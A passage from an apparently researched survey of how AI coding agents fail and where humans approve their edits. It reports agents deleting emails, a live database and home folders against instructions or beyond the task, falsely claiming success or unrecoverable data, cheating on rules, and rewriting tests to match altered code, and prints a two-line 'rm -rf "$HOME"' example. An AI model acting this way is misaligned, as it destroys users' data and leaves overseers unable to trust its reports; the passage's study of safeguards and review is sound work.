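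Unverified assumptions like this one caused 31 percent of the failures, and another 15 percent came from ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement. Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a second model could judge, from only the first part of a run, if the agent could still recover. It recognised 18 percent of the unrecoverable runs when given only the task's name, and 29 percent when also given the main requirements.

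Even with the whole run to read, it is hard to pick out the step that mattered. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, located it by experiment instead. They took 47 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified by an agent using the model Qwen3.6-27B. For each one, they restored the files and the conversation as they stood at various steps, and let the agent continue from there again and again, about 330 times per run in total. The share of continuations that pass the task's tests is an estimate of

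V(hₜ) = the probability of success, given everything up to step t

and the loss at step t is V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ). Suppose an agent solves a task 60 percent of the time from the start. If its chance is still 55 percent after step 9 but 10 percent after step 10, then step 10 accounts for 45 of the 60 points that a failed run loses.

Four OpenAI models that read the transcripts rarely found such steps. Only 7 of their 162 labels marked the largest drop in the chance of success, and two thirds marked steps where the chance did not drop at all. The researchers also tested 10 steps marked by a human annotator and found no drop at 5 of them. These results are a reason to treat the timings from Terminal-Bench as approximate, even though the annotators there mostly agreed with each other.

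About two thirds of the models' labels were also on runs where no single drop accounted for half of the loss. Many failures are therefore gradual, and a reviewer may have no single bad patch to reject.

Restarting from scratch can help if the timing is right. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting at the best measured point would raise expected success from 44 to 57 percent, while restarting where a model had marked the first mistake would lower it by 3 to 8 points. Finding the best point took hundreds of reruns and a reliable set of tests, which nobody has for a new task.

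### Instructions that drop out of the context

When the context is nearly full, most harnesses have the model summarize its work and continue from the summary, a process called compaction. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes the model as having to predict what the rest of the session will need. Each later summary starts from the previous one, so repeated compaction can only discard more, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) argues. If a summary omits an instruction that was recorded nowhere else, the model loses it unless the user repeats it.

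Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, checked which user instructions survive compaction. They had a model extract 269 instructions that users gave before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions, then looked for them in the next summary. Overall, 19 percent were missing. The summaries omitted only 6 percent of the descriptions of what to build, but they omitted 36 percent of the instructions about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone, which are the ones that would limit a runaway edit.

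In another experiment, agents had to recreate a program from its behaviour under three rules, such as not copying the original and not using the internet. The average number of rules omitted rose from about one in the first summary to about two in the tenth, although the harness's prompt included an instruction to keep the user's constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7.

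Whether an agent follows a rule doesn't depend only on whether the rule is still in its context. In this experiment, the agents that cheated began before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain why they started. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) has better evidence of harm, from an agent that was cleaning up an email inbox and had to get approval before deleting anything. Its experiment had 100 sessions, from 20 random seeds and five ways of telling the agent to continue. None had an unapproved deletion before compaction, but 30 did afterwards.

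The rule survived compaction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails without approval in two of those 25 sessions (8 percent) and in 28 of the other 75 (37 percent). When the researchers restated the rule straight after compaction, the share of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13 percent. The summary may explain some of the remaining deletions, since rewriting a conversation can make an open question look settled.

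Exact matching does not prevent a patch from changing a forbidden file. A person who reads the diff and remembers the instruction would easily catch the change, but by then the instruction may exist only in their memory.

### Repairs that go in circles

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One task needed a one-line fix to a function that lost precision when it formatted numbers. Two agents with the same harness took almost the same number of steps on it. Claude 4 Sonnet read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and checked it several times. GPT-4 also found the right file, but its edits produced 28 syntax errors, and it never ran the project's tests.

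GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its many syntax errors are hardly typical of current agents. Later models get stuck in less obvious ways. In 24 percent of the failed Terminal-Bench runs, the agent detected a problem but kept repairing the wrong thing, for a median of 21 further steps. In another 15 percent, it mostly repeated the same approach. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed ones, so a harness could reasonably make an agent reconsider its diagnosis after about ten steps. A hard limit would cut off some slow recoveries.

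All of these repairs can match the file and apply cleanly. Strict matching can even cause a loop, as when the Devstral agent tried the same kind of replacement 183 times. A person watching the diffs would probably step in after the third attempt on one function. Goel and colleagues found that debugging leaves little unneeded code behind, so someone who reads only the finished patch may see no sign of the trouble, and the main loss is time and tokens.

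### Passing the tests but missing the request

All 19 agents failed 12 of the 500 tasks, even though the correct fix for each was at most ten lines in one file. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined the best agent's attempt at each of the 12. It found the right file every time and edited it in ten tasks. In ten of the 12, it treated a symptom or misjudged the scope of the fix.

One of these tasks concerned Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On some high-resolution screens, Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution internally, and a bug caused it to save the doubled value. Each time someone saved and reopened the figure, the resolution doubled again, from 200 to 400 to 800. The project's three-line fix restores the original value before saving. The agent instead changed four files of display code to try to prevent the doubling.

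The agents' fixes for these tasks ran without errors and passed the agents' own tests. Only the benchmark's hidden tests showed that the fixes were wrong, and an exact-match check could not have caught them. A Matplotlib developer might well have asked why a problem with saving figures required changes to four display files. Other readers would have found the patch plausible. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who tested short, much simpler functions missed most of the hidden defects.

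An agent's closing message is not a good substitute for reading the code. In 26 percent of the failed Terminal-Bench runs, the agent used made-up evidence to claim success, usually after the run could no longer be recovered. Rerunning the tests independently would expose many of these claims, but reading the diff might not.

### Code that grows with each request

Most benchmarks end when the agent finishes one task, so the agent never has to build on its own code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 36 problems divided into 196 stages, with each stage building on the one before. At each stage, the agent receives a new specification and the code it wrote earlier, but not the earlier conversation, and hidden tests check the result. One problem starts with a program that searches Python files for text. Later stages add other languages, then searches based on the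 structure of the code, then automatic corrections. An agent that writes the first version only for Python may have to redo much of it.

None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8 percent of the stages. The figure is low partly because tests from earlier stages still count, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests at 28.1 percent of the stages and the tests of core behaviour at 66.8 percent.

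The researchers also measured how the code's structure changed. They gave each function a weight:

mass = CC × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity (CC) is the number of independent paths through a function, and it goes up by roughly one with each condition or loop. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a CC above 10. For example, a 100-line function with a CC of 12 has a mass of 120. If the rest of the program is four 25-line functions, each with a CC of 3 and so a mass of 15, erosion is 120/180, or 0.67. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy.

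| | Agents' code | 473 open-source Python projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Histories in which erosion rose (%) | 77 | 53 |

The comparison with open-source projects is rough because the agents wrote small new programs, while many of the projects were large and mature. Each stage also adds a feature, while a commit may change only one line. The rise within the agents' own work is more convincing. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages, with a pair of almost identical branches for each of seven options.

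Small patches offer little protection against this and may hide it. An agent could add each new branch as an exact-match patch, and a reviewer would see a few reasonable lines that resemble the ones above. The reviewer would have to open the whole function to see the problem.

Telling agents to avoid wordy and overcomplicated code improved their initial code but mostly didn't stop its decline. With this instruction, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 percent. Orlanski and colleagues also cite EvoClaw, a benchmark in which agents build on their own code through 98 milestones. Pass rates on EvoClaw fell from 80 to 38 percent.

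### Files that change during the run

*SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, August 2026) reported that users edited the code during 59 percent of the agent sessions in a public collection of real use. It then tested what happens when such an edit is wrong.

For each of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a separate model wrote a small edit (seven lines on average) that looked plausible but conflicted with the task. The researchers confirmed that even the correct fix would fail if this edit stayed in place. Whenever the agent opened the relevant code, the harness tried to apply the edit and sent a message presenting it as the user's work, up to three times per run. Nine models attempted every task three times with the edits and three times without. The table shows the percentage of tasks that five of these models solved.

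| Model | Working alone | With conflicting edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5 | 79.2 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2 | 40.7 |

The average loss across all nine models was 7.7 points, but the two strongest lost less than 2. Tan and colleagues examined runs that failed on tasks the same model had solved alone. In 63 percent of those runs, the conflicting code was still active at the end. Claude Opus 4.8 more often replaced it with other incorrect code.

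Interruption alone did not seem to cause the failures. When the edits were harmless or helpful, seven of the models solved almost exactly as many tasks as before. On longer tasks, the two strongest models lost 8 and 10 points on DeepSWE and nothing on another benchmark, but each set had only 25 tasks, so a 10-point drop is two or three tasks.

The agents in this study edited files through shell commands, without the checks in a dedicated editing tool. A staleness check would have helped by making them reread a changed file, but most of them needed to recognise that the new code was wrong. Once an agent has reread the file, a patch that quotes the user's faulty line matches exactly. In real work, users usually have a reason for their edits, and an agent that kept them would often be right. The user can best settle the conflict, provided the agent mentions it.

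Agents editing the same files can also interfere with each other. *AgentRoom* (2026) describes a shared workspace that merges simultaneous edits without losing any text. If two agents insert incompatible versions of a function, the merge keeps both and the program no longer compiles. Compiling the code exposes this kind of conflict, which text matching does not detect.

Written instructions also go out of date. Many projects have a file that tells agents which conventions to follow, and it is a natural place for rules that a summary might drop. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex CLI with instruction files that no longer agreed with the project's code. The agents followed the file in 90 percent of 720 choices and the code in 4 percent. Claude Code reported the conflict in its final message in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed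 the file. Codex usually followed the file without mentioning the conflict. An exact-match check would not detect that the new code follows an abandoned convention.

### Deletions and database changes

Most of the failures that made the news involved commands, which patch checks don't examine. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit. According to SaaStr's account, after nine days and more than 100 hours of work, the agent deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and about as many companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

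Fortune (2025) reports that the agent wrongly told Lemkin the data could not be restored, and that Lemkin recovered it. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" attracted a lot of attention but is poor evidence of the cause, since a model can produce a fluent explanation of its behaviour even when that explanation is wrong.

Lemkin was working with the agent throughout, so the run was not unsupervised. But the freeze was apparently only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent could still reach the live database. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and live use, as well as a planning-only mode for the agent. Published apps now get their own live database, according to Replit's documentation. Publishing still applies structural changes from the development database to the live one, including deleted tables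 and columns, so these changes need careful review before publishing.

A year later, users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported similar losses. The AI Incident Database links to several accounts, including one from the entrepreneur Matt Shumer, who said the model had deleted nearly all the files on a Mac. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes complaints from three developers, one of whom said the damage began after the agent had finished the requested task.

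OpenAI investigated what Thibault Sottiaux, who works on Codex there, called "a handful of reports". In the explanation quoted by Willison (2026), most of the deletions happened when users had given Codex full access to the computer, with no sandbox (a restricted area for running commands) and no automatic review. The model tried to create a temporary folder by changing `$HOME`, the setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, and then deleted the real one by mistake. Sottiaux did not publish the commands, but two lines are enough to make this kind of error:

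```
HOME=/tmp/test ./run_tests
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The first line changes `$HOME` only while the tests run. In the second line, `$HOME` refers to the user's real home folder again, so the command deletes everything in it.

A code diff would not have warned anyone in either case, because it doesn't show database rows or files outside the project. Git can't restore data it never stored. A person could have stopped the commands only by reading them before they ran, and people who have already approved dozens of prompts often don't read the next one. Blocking the agent's access to the live database and the user's personal files protects both even when nobody is paying attention.

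A few public complaints aren't enough to estimate how often deletions like these happen. The deletions are probably rare compared with the number of agent runs, but one of them can do far more damage than hundreds of clumsy patches.

### Whether longer runs are more likely to fail

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared three agents on two benchmarks and found that failed runs were on average between 12.6 and 82.5 percent longer than successful ones. Harder tasks take more steps and fail more often, so this difference does not show that running longer causes agents to fail.

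Suppose easy tasks take 20 steps and hard ones take 60, whatever the outcome. An agent attempts ten of each and solves nine easy tasks and one hard one. Its successful runs average 24 steps and its failed runs average 56, more than twice as many, even though length had no effect on the outcome.

Mehtiyev and Assunção could check for this because nearly all of their 19 agents had attempted every task. Each agent's failed runs were longer than its own successful runs, by 14 to 112 percent. They then compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. In this comparison, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for the failed runs.

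The second comparison doesn't show that extra steps help either, because the agents that succeed on a given task tend to have stronger models, which may be more thorough. Agents that read more before their first edit and spent more of their steps on testing solved more tasks, but this may also reflect the model.

Salle and colleagues tested one possible effect of run length by varying how much text could accumulate before the harness summarized it, while keeping the tasks and models the same. The GPT models averaged 15 to 28 summaries per run with the lowest limit and needed at most two with the highest. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same either way. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on one of the three benchmarks, where agents replicate research papers. The experiment used only a few tasks from each benchmark, and the agents could reread their work from disk, which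 makes a poor summary less harmful. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that an agent's performance inevitably declines over a long run.

Simple arithmetic about compounding errors also tends to be too pessimistic. If an agent makes a serious mistake at each step with probability e, and corrects a fraction r of its mistakes, its chance of finishing n steps without an uncorrected one is

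(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

With a 2 percent error rate and no corrections, an agent would get through 100 steps only 13 percent of the time. If it corrected nine mistakes in ten, that would rise to 82 percent. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which they often aren't, but recovery clearly matters. In the Terminal-Bench study, 71 percent of successful runs included at least one error that the agent overcame. In 92 percent of successful runs, the agent responded to an error message before the outcome was settled, compared with 37 percent of failed runs.

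Those runs used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, which are now well behind the best. Later models also succeed on tasks that require large changes. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 working alone solved 64 percent of the DeepSWE tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 56 percent. The reference solutions for these tasks change an average of 730 lines across about seven files.

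## Where to require approval: each edit, each commit or the finished task

Someone who assigns an agent a 730-line change has to decide when the agent must stop for approval. Stopping earlier wastes less work if the approver rejects the change, while stopping later gives the approver more evidence, such as working code and test results, but also more to read.

| Approval point | What the approver sees | Work lost on rejection | When the agent waits |
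|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | A description of the intended change | The planning | Once, before it edits anything |
| Each patch | A diff of a few lines | One edit | At every edit |
| Each commit | A diff of related edits, often with test results | Usually minutes of work | A few times per task |
| Pull request | The complete diff and test results | Up to the whole task | At the end, for hours or days |
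| Action that cannot be undone | A command, and ideally its effects | Only the action | Whenever it reaches one |

Anthropic describes a plan mode for Claude Code in which the agent explores the project and writes a plan, but normally can't edit the source until the user approves. The user can rewrite the plan before approving it, and chooses on approval whether to review each edit too. Catching a misunderstanding takes the least work at this stage. A developer who read "change four display files" in a plan could have stopped the agent that misdiagnosed Matplotlib's saving bug before it wrote any code. But the user can't spot a reversed comparison in code that hasn't been written yet, and the agent may depart from the plan.

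When the user must approve each patch, the agent can spend longer waiting than the user spends reading. If the user is at lunch, the agent may wait an hour for approval of a three-line diff. A commit can contain all the patches needed to rename a function, so the user can judge them together and the harness can run the tests first. This works only if the agent keeps its commits small, since Git allows a commit of 5,000 lines.

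A pull request usually brings in a second person. According to GitHub, someone who asks Copilot for a change can't give one of the required approvals for it. GitHub also requires a person's permission before the project's automatic workflows, which often include its tests, run on Copilot's code, because the workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. This delays feedback to the agent, so administrators can now turn the rule off, as GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains.

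GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announces a setting, off by default, that lets Copilot's review count as a required approval. Administrators can limit it to certain files. If someone pushes new commits after Copilot approves, GitHub cancels the approval, as it does with a human reviewer's. *RevGuard* applies the same principle to single edits. It commits exactly what it previewed and refuses to commit if the files have changed since.

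Many teams struggle to keep up with reviews at this stage. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI. Median review time rose by 441.5 percent, and merges without any review rose by 31.3 percent, as teams went from low to high use of AI. Faros sells tools for this problem, and the teams may have changed in other ways. Still, an approval point offers little protection if people skip it under pressure.

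Actions that cannot be undone need approval at any stage. In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier blocks force pushes (which can overwrite shared history), changes to live databases, and merges of pull requests that no human has approved. To lift a block, the user has to name the specifics, such as the branch, so "you can force-push" isn't enough. The classifier also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, but Anthropic warns that compaction can remove them and recommends a written deny rule for a guarantee.

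### The price of forty reviews

The following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose an agent makes 40 edits, each with a 2 percent chance of a harmful error, and the errors are independent. If a reviewer catches a share c of the errors, the chance that at least one remains is

1 − (1 − 0.02(1 − c))⁴⁰

The first three rows below assume that each edit takes one minute to review. The last row assumes that someone instead reads the combined diff once, in 15 minutes, and catches half of the errors.

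| Review | Chance that a harmful error remains (%) | Average errors remaining | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 0.80 | None |
| Each edit, catching 20% | 48 | 0.64 | 40 minutes |
| Each edit, catching 80% | 15 | 0.16 | 40 minutes |
| Combined diff, catching 50% | 33 | 0.40 | 15 minutes |

The careful reviewer prevents one harmful error for every 63 minutes of reading, and the inattentive one needs 250 minutes. Catching 80 percent of errors in a minute per edit is optimistic, because participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed only 39 percent of the hidden defects. Reading the combined diff prevents one error every 38 minutes but misses more errors, so it suits work where mistakes are easy to fix later.

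Real errors often share a cause. The software company madewithlove gives the example of a function that charges a late fee after 30 days instead of 14, with a test that expects the fee on day 31. The test passes because the same misreading produced both it and the code. If a single misreading with a 2 percent chance caused every error in the task, the chance of at least one error would be 2 percent instead of 55 percent, but all 40 edits would be wrong when it happened. The average number of errors would still be 0.8.

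Linked errors also make repeated reviews less useful. A reviewer who knows the 14-day rule could stop the agent at the first patch and avoid the other 39, but one who doesn't know it would approve all 40. For this kind of error, an extra minute is probably better spent checking the plan than the patches.

### Making a group of edits reversible

Rejecting work is easy only if a developer can remove it without removing anything else. Git can reverse one commit and keep the rest, as long as later work doesn't depend on it. Git can also create a worktree, a second working copy of the project in its own folder. The agent edits there, and the developer merges the result or deletes the folder.

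A checkpoint is a snapshot that the harness takes automatically. Claude Code takes one before each message from the user, so a message that leads to 100 actions has only one restore point. Checkpoints cover edits made with the file-editing tools, but Anthropic warns that they don't cover shell commands, most edits by subagents (helper agents that the main one starts) or files that are links to other files. If an agent edits ten files with its tools and an eleventh with a script, rewinding restores only the ten, which may leave the project in a state it was never in before. Rewinding also doesn't restore folders that were moved or deleted, or files on other machines, according to Anthropic's page for developers who build their own agents.

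Git has gaps too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that even inside the project, Git doesn't track files the user has told it to ignore, which are often large or sensitive. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. Even a complete copy of the files may not be enough. *DeltaBox* (2026) notes that restoring files leaves running programs in a state that no longer matches them. A test server, for example, may keep using settings that no longer exist on disk.

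Nothing on the developer's computer can undo an email, a payment or a request to another company's server. In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, Yan (2025) suggests a compensating action for these cases, such as shutting down a cloud server that the agent started by mistake. This limits the damage but doesn't restore the earlier state, since the owner still pays for the time the server ran. If an agent reveals a password, the owner has to change it.

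### Systems that treat edits as transactions

A transaction is a group of changes that a system either keeps or discards together. Yan's prototype treats each risky command as a transaction. It copies the project, runs the command, and restores the copy if the command reports failure. The prototype would keep the result of a command that deleted the wrong file but reported success. In Yan's timing test, installing a package took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69, an increase of 39 percent, although the paper states 14.5 percent.

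*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a file system that holds back every change until the user commits it. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files changed and lets it return to an earlier snapshot. Reading a secret can't be undone, so the system can require permission before the agent opens a sensitive file.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Claude Code on its own prevented the damage in only one task, by asking the user. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it took the changes for normal behaviour, but the user still had to approve or reject them. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to notice. On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS reduced the average number of interruptions from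 0.9 to 0.4, with almost the same success rate.

*Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) moves approval from individual actions to the commit. Each agent works in an isolated copy, and the system requests approval before merging the agent's changes into the real project. It can run a test or compile the code before the merge, and it cancels the whole merge if another agent has made conflicting changes to the same lines. In 50 scripted tasks of 30 steps each, approving every change took 860 prompts, while approving each commit took 50. At an assumed five seconds per prompt, the user's time fell from 71.7 minutes to 4.2.

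This saving assumes that a person can read a whole task's changes as quickly as one small edit. The 860 prompts come to about 17 per task, or 86 seconds, so approving commits saves reading time only if reviewing the full diff takes less time than that. Either way, approving commits interrupts the user far less often. Zhao also tested a one-hour permission that reduced the 50 prompts to one, but then nobody has to look at the other 49 commits. Aegis OS makes an exception for build scripts and workflow files, which always need explicit approval because they can later run outside the isolated copy.

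*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also holds back effects that would leave the computer. Suppose an agent reads a log containing a password, summarizes it and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, but the message may reveal the password. Cordon queues the message until it has checked the whole sequence. It stopped all 45 risky workflows in the researchers' own test, compared with 14 for checks modelled on existing defences. It undid local changes in about 4 milliseconds, but it can't recall a message after releasing it.

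### Combining small edits with automatic checks

These systems make bad edits easier to discard, but a person or an automated check still has to recognise them. *PatchWrite* (August 2026), the manuscript editor mentioned earlier, checks each edit automatically and undoes any that fail. It doesn't edit code, so its results show how checking and undoing edits work together, but not how well they would protect software.

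The model can replace a range of up to 40 numbered lines. PatchWrite then compiles the document and searches the compiler's log for serious errors, because the compiler often produces a PDF despite them. It also checks that every citation exists in the document's records and that every number in the results appears in the experiment log.

The main test with a live model had 192 jobs, made by planting eight kinds of fault in each of 24 short articles. The model, qwen3.7-plus, had one attempt at each. PatchWrite accepted 144 edits. The other 48, or 25 percent, would have fallen back to rewriting a whole section, which puts unrelated text at risk again. All 48 failed because the model tried to delete a faulty line by replacing it with nothing, and PatchWrite doesn't allow an empty replacement.

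The researcher, Weiwei Yang, then told the model to turn such lines into comments, which the compiler ignores. PatchWrite accepted all 192 edits, but the share of accepted edits that passed a strict test of the repair fell from 93.75 to 84.9 percent. The number of faults fixed by that standard still rose, from 135 to 163. Most of the remaining failures were 24 undefined commands that the model had commented out. They no longer had any effect, but the strict test counted them as failures because the text was still there.

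The instruction didn't solve the problem for every model. Kimi K2.6 fell back in 24 jobs, 23 of which involved a fault that had given qwen3.7-plus no trouble. The checks also missed an error in one accepted edit, which replaced an invented citation with a real one that belonged to a different claim.

For code, the closest equivalent is to save a version whenever the tests pass. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) identified five runs on SWE-bench Verified in which the agent wrote the correct fix and later overwrote or corrupted it. Saving each version that passed would have recovered all five fixes. However, the researchers used the benchmark's own tests, and a simple implementation would run the tests 10 to 40 times as often.

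### Developers who review small steps

In *The AI-Ready Software Developer #7*, Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, similarly recommends committing when the tests pass and going back to the last commit when they fail. Gorman has the model solve one problem at a time, because models are much better at writing code than at modifying it and small faults soon get in the way of later changes. In *Coding Is When We’re Least Productive* (2026), Gorman adds that developers should generate code only as fast as they can understand it. That requires fast tests and a developer willing to give up some speed.

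In *A workflow for Agentic Engineering* (2026), David Vujic gives a different reason for reviewing the source and steering the agent as it works. Vujic considers testing too difficult to rely on as heavily as some developers do when they expect complete coverage to guarantee good code. Edward Yang, who blogs as ezyang (2026), advises anyone who wants to understand every line to treat the model as "a really fast typist", not an independent colleague. Both approaches need someone who is present throughout and already knows roughly what the code should look like, so neither would work for an agent that runs overnight.

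Willison (2026) says that, at a minimum, team members should review their own pull requests before sending them to colleagues. Otherwise the first person to read the code is a colleague who didn't ask for it.

### Developers who rely on tests and specifications

In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes leaving Codex to work for about two and a half days on ShellSyntaxTree, a program that breaks shell commands into their parts. Stannard rarely reads its code, but another of Stannard's programs uses ShellSyntaxTree to recognise commands that the user has already approved, so a wrong result could let an unapproved command run.

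Stannard gives three conditions for working this way:

- The task is narrow. ShellSyntaxTree doesn't judge whether a command is safe, and it reports when a command is too complex to analyse.
- Checking is cheap. The program can process thousands of example commands with known answers in under a minute.
- Failures come back quickly. Stannard tries each new version in the program that depends on it, and adds any mistakes to the examples.

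Most software doesn't meet these conditions, and Stannard says developers should still read most code that models write.

Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer whose methods Osmani describes, runs 20 to 30 agents at once and merges about 40 pull requests a day, mostly without reading the code. Chen puts the effort into detailed plans before the agents start, has an automated reviewer check the code before it merges, and steps in when an agent gets stuck. Osmani finds this reasonable for someone who works alone, but warns that a team with many users and an old codebase works under different conditions.

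Latent Space's *How to Kill the Code Review* proposes that people write the acceptance criteria and read the code only when a check fails. The criteria have to come from the specification, because criteria based on the agent's code would repeat the agent's misunderstandings. A person who wrote "charge the fee after 14 days" would catch the late-fee error without reading the function. But someone has to think of each requirement in advance, and specifications often omit behaviour that everyone takes for granted, such as leaving unrelated accounts unchanged.

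Many developers decide how closely to review a change by the kind of code it affects. A writer at Three Dots Labs often skips reading the code that controls how a page looks, because mistakes there are usually visible, and reads critical parts closely. Willison (2026) argues that reading every line was never the most effective way to check a change. Osmani recommends reviewing according to the damage a mistake could do, so a payment system gets tests, two different AI reviewers and a person who knows the system, while a small configuration change gets an automatic check and a glance. Osmani also reads changes to tests more carefully than changes to the code, because an agent that has altered the program's behaviour may then alter the test to match.
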